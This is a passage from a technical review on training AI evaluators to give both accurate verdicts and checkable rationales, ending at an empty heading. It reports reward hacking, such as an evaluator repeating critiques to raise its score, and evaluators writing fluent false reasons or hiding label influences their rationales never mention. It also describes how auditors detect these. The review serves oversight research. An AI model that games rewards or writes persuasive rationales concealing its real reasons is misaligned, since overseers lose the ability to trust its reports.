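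Reports of illegible reasoning can also be unreliable. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 had often written gibberish while answering 100 hard science questions. With a different company hosting the model, the share of highly illegible responses fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The original experimenter agreed that a faulty hosting setup had probably contaminated the first results. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, although researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models.

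The original experimenter had also collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions to test whether more legible responses were more often correct. Overall, legibility and correctness had very little correlation, though accuracy rose with legibility on many individual questions and fell on others. This is close to the test the covariance condition requires, because it compares responses to the same question, but the hosting problem may have affected these results too.

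Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure legibility without relying on a grader's opinion. They give a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, let it finish the problem, and repeat this with longer portions. The score, called transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across all portions. If the weak model fails until it has seen 60% of the reasoning and succeeds from then on, the score is about 40%.

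The paper applies this to 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. It reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for transfer utility. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first for transfer utility. The correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings on the two measures is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

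Transfer utility predicted how well a weak model could check mathematical reasoning. When models made their own mistakes, weak checkers scored an F1 of 0.80 on Kimi K2's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On the logic puzzles, checkers raised fewer false alarms when transfer utility was high, but they didn't catch more errors. On the science questions, high transfer utility had no reliable benefit once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the checkers didn't know enough science. Roytburg and colleagues note that these are correlations, so training a model for higher transfer utility might not make its errors easier to catch.

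They also found almost no relationship between transfer utility and the scores from three existing reward models. A developer who uses such a reward model can't assume that it will give higher scores to reasoning that a weaker model can use.

### From solvers to evaluators

If an evaluator works out its verdict as it writes, training it to write more checkable reasoning could make it less accurate, an effect called a legibility tax. Long reasoning raised a small Qwen3 judge's accuracy by about ten points on RewardBench, and a reward for simple, easily checked text might remove some of that gain. The developer could leave the reasoning alone and have a separate model write the explanation, as Kim and Lee did. This would preserve the accuracy of the verdicts, but the explanations might not reflect how the evaluator reached them. Kirchner and colleagues also note that training pressure on the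 reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intentions, which is another reason to leave it alone.

The game would also be harder to run on verdicts than on school mathematics. A guessed verdict is right much more often than a guessed answer to a mathematics problem, so an evaluator could often earn the helpful prover's reward with a lucky verdict and a convincing but false reason. Weak verifiers can also check arithmetic more easily than a claim about medicine or the merits of a research proposal, as the science results suggest.

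The verifier in the game is an evaluator, and it became harder to fool over the rounds. But it gives only a score, so we can't infer from its improvement how rewarding legible rationales in training would affect verdicts.

None of these experiments trained an evaluator to write rationales that others could check. A direct test would train two copies of an evaluator on the same comparisons. Researchers would reward the first only for correct verdicts. They would reward the second for correct verdicts and also when a weak verifier could tell from its rationale whether the verdict was right. A sneaky copy would supply convincing rationales for wrong verdicts. The researchers would then compare the two copies' accuracy with the answers shown in both orders, and ask people with limited time to judge the verdicts from the rationales. If the second copy were less accurate, the difference would be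 a legibility tax on verdicts. If people accepted more of its right verdicts but also more of its wrong ones, the added reward would have made its rationales more persuasive without making them easier to check.

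## Can one reward improve both the explanation and the verdict?

One reward can improve both, at least where developers have gold labels. Gated rewards did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and *R-Align*, and Critique-RL's two-stage training improved both verdicts and advice. These methods differ in how they combine the rationale's score with the verdict's, and some combinations can still favour a wrong verdict.

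### Four designs, four judgments

Suppose a grader who is easily impressed by fluent text scores the quality of the rationales for the four earlier judgments of how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. The scores below are invented.

| Judgment | Quality | Added bonus, weight 2 | Product | Correct-first score | Same-verdict comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good reasons, right verdict | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.93 | Preferred |
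| Bad reasons, right verdict | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Good reasons, wrong verdict | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 | Not used |
| False but fluent reasons, wrong verdict | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.30 | Not used |

With the added bonus, the reward is 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one, plus the weight times the quality score. In this example, the fluent wrong judgment gets a higher reward than a right one. This happens whenever the wrong judgment's quality score is higher and the weight times the difference exceeds 1. If quality scores range from 0 to 1, a weight below 1 prevents it.

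The correct-first score adds a quality bonus, weighted at 0.5, to the score for a correct verdict, then divides the total by 1.5 to keep it between 0 and 1. Its effect depends on how training uses it. If the developer only compares pairs of judgments, a right one always beats a wrong one. Group scoring is less safe, because every judgment in a group can be wrong. Suppose four wrong judgments have quality scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Standardising the rewards gives the first an advantage of +1.73 at any positive weight, so a small bonus reinforces the most fluent mistake as strongly as a large one.

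The gated reward multiplies the verdict score by the rationale score. It gives all four wrong judgments zero, so the group provides no training signal. But a right verdict with a worthless rationale also gets zero. Developers can avoid this by giving every right verdict a reward of 1 and adding the rationale bonus only when the verdict is right.

Same-verdict comparisons pair two judgments that both reach the right verdict, so they can't favour a wrong one. The evaluator also can't learn from them which verdict is right, so developers use them alongside another signal.

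### Why gating works

In the idealised calculation, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward R and A, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For the product, R = A × Q. Multiplying R by A again changes nothing, so

Cov(R, A) = mean(R) − mean(R) × mean(A) = mean(R) × (1 − accuracy)

This is never negative if no quality score is negative. A poor grader may reinforce bad rationales, but it can't lower accuracy on that question.

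An added bonus with weight w gives

Cov(R, A) = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 + w × gap)

where the gap is the average quality of right judgments minus that of wrong ones. Accuracy falls only if wrong judgments outscore right ones by more than 1/w. In the earlier worked example, fluent wrong judgments outscored right ones by 0.3, so the bonus could lower accuracy only with a weight above 3.3.

Both results assume a correct label and a model that can shift probability on one question without affecting others.

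### A proof verifier that could invent faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of mathematical proofs with a reward calculated by multiplying its components. The verifier lists a proof's faults and then gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs to provide gold labels. At first, the reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the expert's, provided the output had the right format.

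That reward depended only on the verdict. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score, justify it with faults that didn't exist, and still earn full reward.

The researchers therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. Otherwise it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains misstatements or its score doesn't match the faults it found. The new reward was

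reward = format × (1 − score error) × meta-verifier's grade

On proofs held back from training, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Shao and colleagues report that its accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same, though they don't give the figure. Rewarding better explanations therefore did not appear to make the verifier less accurate.

However, the meta-verifier that awarded the 0.96 also supplied the reward, so training would likely raise its grades even if experts saw no improvement in the analyses. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in a study of answers, where quality scores rose when the reward used the same prompt as the evaluation.

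Expert grading of the finished system offers some independent support. The system used the verifier to guide a long search, and it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. A verifier that often reported nonexistent faults would have rejected many of them. But the results also depended on a strong proof writer and a lot of computation, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

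### Partial credit and leniency

Multiplying the verdict score by the explanation score can still favour a wrong verdict if wrong verdicts get partial credit, as they could with this verifier. Suppose an expert scores a proof 0. One analysis finds a real but minor error, misses the fatal one and scores the proof 0.5, so its reward is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another correctly scores the proof 0 but cites only invented faults, so its reward is 1 × 0 = 0. The less accurate verdict gets the higher reward, which a developer might accept because the accurate one looks like luck.

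The meta-verifier also treats approval and rejection differently. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Rewarding this grade alone would encourage the verifier to approve everything. The score error prevents that for proofs the verifier can judge, but may not be enough for those it has difficulty judging.

Suppose a verifier can't tell apart the proofs in a batch, of which 40% are sound and 60% are fatally flawed. When it rejects a flawed proof, the fault it names is real 60% of the time, and otherwise the analysis scores 0. Approving every proof gets an average reward of 0.4, while rejecting every proof gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reward therefore favours approval, although approval is right only 40% of the time. The earlier guarantee doesn't apply because the verifier has to treat different questions alike.

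Shao and colleagues found no change in accuracy, so their results show no sign of such a shift, though one could occur without changing a single accuracy figure. Kong and colleagues reduce the risk by giving their meta-judge experts' notes, so the evaluator can lose reward for missing a known error. They also use what they call pessimistic verification, in which the evaluator checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. This catches errors that a single check often misses, but it also rejects more sound proofs. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, eight checks would reject about a third of them.

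### Ranking judgments instead of adding rewards

Sun and colleagues use the correct-first score to choose pairs of judgments for training. Their quality score combines soundness, coverage and decision support, and how they calculate each one affects which rationales are preferred.

To measure soundness, a model splits the rationale into claims and records which claims depend on which. Each claim gets a score for whether the evidence supports it and whether it follows from earlier claims. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

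To score coverage, a model that hasn't seen the rationale lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison and weights each by importance. Each claim can match only one issue, and an unsound claim earns less credit.

If a rationale leaves out a criterion, decision support counts that criterion against the answer the rationale favors. On science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a rationale establishes only that A is more correct, the calculation treats B as better on everything else. The margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which rescales to a score of 0.40. Showing that A also follows the instructions better raises the score to 0.65. A rationale that stops after finding the decisive error therefore scores lower than one that also works through lesser criteria, which may encourage longer explanations.

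The researchers collected eight judgments of each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. What they did next depended on the verdicts:

- If some were right and some wrong, they paired the judgment with the highest correct-first score with the one with the lowest.
- If all were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst, provided the quality scores differed by more than 0.25.
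- If all were wrong, they discarded the judgments.

This produced about 8,000 pairs, of which roughly 3,000 compared judgments with the same verdict. The evaluator first imitated the highest-scoring judgments and then learned from the pairs. In a mixed group, the rejected judgment is the wrong one with the worst rationale. In the table, that is the judgment scoring 0.20, so the fluent wrong judgment never appears in a pair and training doesn't directly discourage it.

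### How much did the same-verdict comparisons add?

Adding the same-verdict comparisons to verdict-only training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. These figures appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the gain there is about 12 pairs. The comparisons may not account for all of the improvement, because the two JudgeBench scores match those the paper gives for verdict-only training and for the full method. The full method also uses rationale quality to choose which judgments the evaluator imitates.

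Qwen3-8B improved by similar amounts under the full method. Its accuracy was 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% under verdict-only training. Its rationales also improved. The share with conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, while unsupported claims of correctness fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

The benefit depended on how the researchers combined the three quality scores. With an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean (the cube root of the product), a rationale that scores 0 on one of them can still get 0.67 overall. When Sun and colleagues built the training pairs with the ordinary average, accuracy in both orders was 43.0% on RM-Bench, nearly four points below verdict-only training, and 40.6% on JudgeBench, slightly above it. The RM-Bench result is some of the most direct evidence that a poorly designed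 rationale score can make verdicts less accurate, even when the ranking always puts right verdicts first. Averaging may have lowered accuracy there by letting training favour rationales whose arguments don't support their own verdict. The paper gives no error bars for this comparison, so it would be worth repeating with several training runs.

### Where combined rewards went wrong

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues gave an evaluator a bonus for matching human critiques only when its verdict was right. Average accuracy was 61.6% with a verdict-only reward, 62.8% with the bonus given regardless of the verdict, and 63.4% with the bonus limited to correct verdicts. Even the unrestricted bonus improved on rewarding verdicts alone, as the calculation predicts for a modest bonus tied to human reasons. Restricting the bonus added only 0.6 points on average,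 and the evaluator trained without the restriction did better on two of the benchmarks. Later in training, however, that evaluator's progress stalled or reversed.

More seriously, in long training runs the evaluator learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its score for matching the human critique. Its responses became very long, and its reward for correct verdicts fell. The paper gives no figures for these runs and doesn't say whether the bonus was gated. The researchers then told the grading model to check for repetition first. An earlier version of the reward measured only how many of the human's points the evaluator recovered. That version led it to list far too many criticisms, and the evaluator's benchmark scores fell.

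Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also tried using them for only half the data and rewarding verdicts alone on the rest. This did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on all the data, which they attribute to the inconsistency between the two rewards. Training a model to predict the missing bonuses worked better, especially when they kept updating it. Without updates, its predictions became less accurate as the evaluator's writing changed.

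*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a second task to verdict-only training. The evaluator saw two of its own analyses of the same pair of answers and learned to choose the one that had led to the right verdict. This can never favour a wrong verdict. But nobody checked whether the reasoning in the chosen analysis was sound, so one that reached the right verdict by luck would beat a careful one that reached the wrong verdict.

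Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 73.5% to 75.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 76.1% to 76.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, training on the new task helped more than an equal amount of extra verdict training. Too much training on the new task slightly reduced accuracy, and Qin and colleagues suggest this was because it distracted the model from its main task.

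The larger model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.0% on RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 kinds of task, although another table in the paper lists the verdict-only score as 73.9%. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, accuracy in both orders fell more, from 67.0% to 58.4%. The same measure rose by about five points on RewardBench and seven on RM-Bench, so the average can rise even when accuracy falls substantially on some tasks.

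### When labels are wrong or missing

All of these designs rely on gold labels. If a label is wrong, a gated reward goes only to wrong verdicts, and the largest rewards go to those with the most convincing rationales.

In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a correction depends on a doubtful label. A user asks for short replies. One response simply agrees, while the other also asks how it can help. The second is labelled as better. In its first analysis, the evaluator preferred the first response because the extra question was unnecessary. The method replaced this analysis with one that praised "proactive engagement". The paper presents this as a successful correction, but many readers would find the rejected analysis more persuasive.

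The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the errors contain little pattern for an evaluator to learn. But if annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the evaluator can learn the same preference, and the rationale reward will train it to defend that preference.

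Even automatic labels in mathematics can be unreliable. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer checkers varied by 41 points, mainly because of how they handled spaces. When only a few trustworthy labels are available, developers can use them for audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tests this approach, using true labels in training only through audits. Its checker reads only the last part of an answer, so it gives correct answers and shortcuts the same reward.

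Replacing labels with a model's predictions has had mixed results. In one test by Wang and colleagues, half the data had no human critiques. For that half, the model that predicted bonuses also set the whole reward, so gold verdicts no longer affected it. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator did about as well as before (55.8% against 55.5%). An 8-billion-parameter evaluator's average score fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and its RewardBench 2 score fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

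*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar risk when judges are used to train other models. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason first got steadily higher scores from those judges, while their scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned reward should at least be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct, and should stay calibrated as the policy changes. A gate could then give less reward where the label is doubtful. But checking calibration also requires some trusted labels.

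### Does a meta-judge only move the problem up a level?

One reward can partly improve both. Suppose an evaluator invents a fault in 20% of its judgments, and a meta-judge misses a quarter of these faults when the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Then 5% of judgments still contain an uncaught invented fault. If the meta-judge tends to accept the same false claims as the evaluator, the figure stays close to 20%. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking AI judges has limited value because the judges have similar biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true.

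Shao and colleagues make the opposing case, arguing that checking whether a reported fault exists is easier than finding it and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They used such checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived checking, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

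This argument applies only to reported faults. If every analysis misses a fault in a proof, a meta-judge that only checks reported faults can't detect it, so the process would label the proof correct and train the next verifier to approve similar proofs. Repeated analysis helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes catches.

The verifier then takes the place of the gold label. When Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer, it had to evaluate its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on whether its score matched the verifier's and its analysis passed the meta-verifier's check. The other 76% was the verifier's score for the proof. If the proof is worthless and the verifier scores it 0, a writer that also scores it 0 earns 0.24, and one that gives it full marks earns nothing. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof full marks, the writer earns 1 for falsely giving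 it full marks too, and only 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0.

People still provided the labels that trained the first verifier and meta-verifier, and experts could grade the final competition proofs. For work that no expert can check, developers need labels from another source. Shao and colleagues point to proof assistants such as Lean, which guarantee that a proof is correct once it is written in a formal language and the software accepts it. These tools can establish whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no comparable check exists for most of the preferences in HelpSteer3.

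## How would an auditor detect that explanations and verdicts have come apart?

An auditor would save copies of the evaluator, called checkpoints, at several points in training and score each one's verdicts and rationales separately. If rationale scores rise while accuracy falls, the two have diverged. Accuracy can stay level for a while as the problem builds, so the auditor should also count the wrong verdicts that come with good explanations. Another approach is to change something, such as the evidence, the verdict or the order of the answers, and check what else changes. Most of these tests work without gold labels.

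### Scoring the checkpoints

The auditor should test every checkpoint on the same questions, using ones that have trusted gold labels and don't appear in the training data. The auditor should also test the model from before training and, if feasible, a copy trained with a verdict-only reward. Without that copy, the auditor can detect a fall in accuracy but can't tell whether the rationale reward caused it.

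A grader then scores the rationales without knowing the verdicts, the gold labels or which checkpoint produced each rationale. A grader who knows that a verdict is right may find its reasons more convincing, which would make the correlation between quality and correctness look stronger than it is. Most rationales state the verdict, so the auditor has to delete those sentences as well as the verdict itself. The remaining arguments may still reveal it.

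With the verdict hidden, the auditor can also ask the grader which answer the rationale supports. If the grader picks A and the evaluator picked B, either the verdict contradicts the rationale or the rationale is too vague to support a choice. This test adds one question per rationale and needs no gold labels. It can't detect a false rationale that supports a wrong verdict.

The same grader should score the explanations from every checkpoint, and it should not be the meta-judge that supplied the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 used its meta-judge for both. People should also grade a sample, since two AI graders may give high scores to the same empty phrases.

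### Counting well-explained mistakes

The table shows invented results for 2,000 questions. The auditor counts a rationale as good if its score passes a threshold fixed before the audit.

| | Start | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict, good rationale | 900 | 1,150 | 1,210 |
| Right verdict, poor rationale | 700 | 450 | 350 |
| Wrong verdict, good rationale | 60 | 170 | 290 |
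| Wrong verdict, poor rationale | 340 | 230 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the rationale is good | 94% | 87% | 81% |
| Correlation of quality with correctness | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

At the middle checkpoint, the number of well-explained wrong verdicts has nearly tripled. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the share of good rationales would see an improvement, because accuracy is unchanged and the share has risen from 48% to 66%. By the end, verdicts with good rationales are right 81% of the time, barely more often than verdicts in general.

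The correlation in the table pools different questions, so a better check is to collect, say, eight judgments of each question and compare explanation quality with verdict correctness within each question. This requires eight times as many judgments, and questions on which all eight verdicts agree add nothing to the comparison.

The auditor should also split the errors into false alarms (right answers rejected) and misses (wrong answers accepted). For evaluators that choose between two answers, the auditor can instead compare accuracy when the better answer is longer with accuracy when it is shorter. These results help distinguish the four mechanisms that could lower accuracy. For example, more false alarms would suggest that the reward favours finding fault.

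### How many questions does the audit need?

An auditor needs about 1,960 questions to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78% if both checkpoints judge the same questions and 10% of verdicts switch from right to wrong or wrong to right. If each checkpoint judges different questions, the auditor needs about 6,500 per checkpoint. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size).

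For the same questions, the formula, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* credits to a 1987 paper by Connor, is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

Here d is the share of verdicts that change between right and wrong, in either direction, and δ is the fall in accuracy. The constant 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02,

n = (1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.842 × 0.3156)² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,960

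A two-point fall then means that 6% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right.

For separate questions, with p₁ and p₂ as the two accuracies, the formula is

n per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ δ²

which gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500.

Using the same questions helps because checkpoints of one model mostly get the same ones right and wrong. The auditor would need 980 questions if only 5% of verdicts changed, and about 3,920 if 20% changed. If the two checkpoints' errors were unrelated, about a third of verdicts would change, and the auditor would again need about 6,500 questions.

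A small pilot can give a rough value for d but not for δ, which an auditor should set to the smallest fall that would matter in practice. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of AI diagnosis, used a pilot of 30 cases and planned for an 18-point difference between two models. But seven of the pilot cases favoured one model and four favoured the other, which is a difference of 10 points. Detecting that would take about 440 cases by this formula, not the 156 that the study calculated.

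The formula also shows that earlier experiments using AQuA's 254 questions could reliably detect only falls of about 5.6 points or more, even if just 10% of verdicts changed.

### Testing the difference

Once the results are in, McNemar's test compares the two kinds of change. If b verdicts went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the difference is significant at the 5% level when

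(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) > 3.84

With 196 changed verdicts out of 1,960, b must exceed c by at least 28, an observed fall of 1.4 points. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version of the test and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less power, although the choice matters little with nearly 200 changes.

Testing several checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditor compares five checkpoints with the starting model, the simplest remedy is to require 1% significance for each comparison, which raises the number of questions needed to about 2,920. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that applies a slightly less demanding correction. Chandrahas used it on published scores for nine models on 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

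Some verdicts change because the model's outputs vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An auditor could likewise run the starting checkpoint twice. If 7% of verdicts change between those runs and 10% change between checkpoints, most of the 10% may be noise.

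Averaging several runs of each question reduces this noise. In an example with 198 questions from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But ten runs of one question shouldn't be counted as ten questions, because treating related results as independent can make an estimate look far too precise. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Miller also advises against making the model's output less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

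An auditor who finds no significant fall in accuracy can't conclude that accuracy held steady. With 1,960 questions and 10% of verdicts changed, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so a measured change of zero means only that a fall larger than that is unlikely.

The auditor needs separate samples to measure misses and false alarms. Detecting a two-percentage-point rise in the miss rate requires 1,960 wrong answers if 10% of the verdicts on them change. If one answer in five is wrong, the auditor needs 9,800 questions to get that many.

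### Can the gold labels be trusted?

Random errors in the labels make a fall in accuracy harder to detect. If 10% of the labels on pairs of answers are wrong, a true fall of 2 points appears as a fall of 1.6, and the number of questions needed to detect it rises from 1,960 to about 3,060.

An evaluator can also learn systematic errors and still score well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested five public sets of labels with simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench conversations. RewardBench's developers had tried to keep long answers from having an advantage, but choosing the shorter answer matched the label on 59.7% of pairs.

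On such a set, an evaluator could shift from checking answers to counting words and lose little accuracy. An auditor can look for this shift by training a similar surface-only predictor and reporting the evaluator's accuracy separately on the questions the predictor gets wrong. If the evaluator gets worse on those questions and better on the rest, the way it decides has changed, even if its overall accuracy has barely moved.

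### Editing the judgment

An auditor should also check that the grader would detect a bad rationale. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues tested their own scores by damaging 2,000 judgments. They replaced the evidence with invented details, removed the parts that supported the verdict, or reversed the verdict without changing the rationale. They counted an edit as detected if the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.05.

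| Edit | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Soundness depends only on the claims, so it detected 90.5% of the invented evidence but only 1.0% of the reversed verdicts. Decision support, which compares the claims with the verdict, detected 95.5% of the reversals. A developer who rewarded soundness alone would therefore hardly ever penalise an evaluator for giving a verdict that contradicts its own claims.

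Missing reasons were the hardest flaw to detect, and even the overall score missed about a third of the removals. The scores also fell after some harmless edits. Adding a true advantage of the losing answer lowered the overall score by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases, and adding true but irrelevant details did so in 20.5%. A reward based on this score could therefore discourage an evaluator from mentioning the losing answer's merits.

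These detection rates probably overstate what an auditor could achieve on ordinary rationales. Sun and colleagues compared each damaged judgment with its original, but an auditor normally has no undamaged version. Real flaws may also be subtler than deliberate ones. However, the auditor can run the test without gold labels, because they know what each edit damaged. The main extra work is a second grading of each judgment and some human checking of the edits.

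The same edits can test whether the rationale affects the evaluator's own verdict. The auditor gives the edited rationale back to the evaluator as though the evaluator had just written it, and the evaluator then gives a new verdict. If the verdicts stay the same after the auditor removes the key reasons or invents evidence for the other answer, the rationale probably has little influence on them. But a verdict may also stay the same because the evaluator can tell from the answers themselves that the edited text is wrong, or because the remaining reasons are enough to support it.

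### Editing the answers and swapping their order

The auditor can also edit one of the answers, rather than the rationale, and check whether the rationale changes to match. Sun and colleagues made small edits to 1,000 pairs of answers, with each edit changing something important to the comparison. They measured how often the rationale's assessment of that issue changed and how often the rationale still included a claim that was no longer true.

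| Model | Updated its assessment | Repeated an outdated claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 93.4% | 7.3% |

After training on both verdicts and rationales, the models' explanations followed the evidence more closely. For Qwen3-8B before training, the share of rationales that updated their assessment and the share that repeated the outdated claim add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have done both. The figures describe only the rationales, and an evaluator could rewrite its reasons after every edit and still choose its verdict by length.

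To test verdicts, Chen and colleagues recommend pairing edits that should change the verdict with edits that should not. They asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit affected only the wording or layout, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict. They caught claims that had been broadened to cover more situations 12 percentage points more often than claims that had only been made more certain.

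An auditor needs to measure how often the evaluator changes its verdict after harmless edits and how often it does so after important ones. An evaluator that never changes its verdict passes every test with harmless edits, and one that changes its verdict after any edit passes every test with important ones. Harmless edits are easy to make, but people should confirm that the important ones change the correct verdict. If a model makes that judgment instead, the audit may only show that two models agree.

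Swapping the order of the answers is the easiest harmless edit to test, since it needs only one more judgment per pair. It can considerably change how much an evaluator seems to have improved. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate good judgments, its accuracy in the original order rose by 3.3 points, but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by only 0.2. Later training on pairs of better and worse judgments raised that share by another 9.1 points.

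Without gold labels, the auditor can still measure how often the evaluator chooses the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. For Qwen3-8B, that rate rose from 67.9% before training to 81.4% at the end. This test can't reveal a bias towards longer answers.

### Influences that the rationale never mentions

An evaluator may rely on something its rationale leaves out. An auditor can check for this by swapping irrelevant labels between two answers, as in the test that gave GPT-4o invented dates. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran an earlier version of that test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories.

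On the factual pairs, swapping the dates shifted Gemini's choices by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 30. Labels about the author also affected choices. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by an AI model, and 61% when the labels were swapped.

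Neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons, and both wrote instead about qualities such as clarity and completeness. With only 100 pairs, some of the smaller shifts, of four or five points, could be due to chance. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so the labels may have affected more verdicts than it shows.

An evaluator can mention a label and still rely on it. In Marioriyad and colleagues' larger 2026 study, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B often cited the dates on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. An auditor should therefore track both the shift and how often explanations mention the label across checkpoints. If the shift stays the same while the mentions disappear, training has made the explanations less informative about the verdicts.

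Reading thousands of rationales takes a long time, so researchers often have a model search them instead, but the model can be inaccurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports on a detector that looked for reasoning in which a model said a hint had influenced its answer. The detector agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the cases were real, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right about 84% of the time.

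A simple word search has the opposite weakness. It counts too many rationales as admissions of relying on the label, because a rationale may repeat the label in order to reject it. An auditor can treat the number of matches as an upper limit and have people read them.

The test needs no gold labels and only two judgments per pair for each type of label, but it covers only the influences the auditor thinks to test. Tapwal and colleagues broaden it by also counting invented details and stereotypes that appear in the reasons when labels change, but those counts depend on the model that scores the reasons.

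### Asking graders the right question

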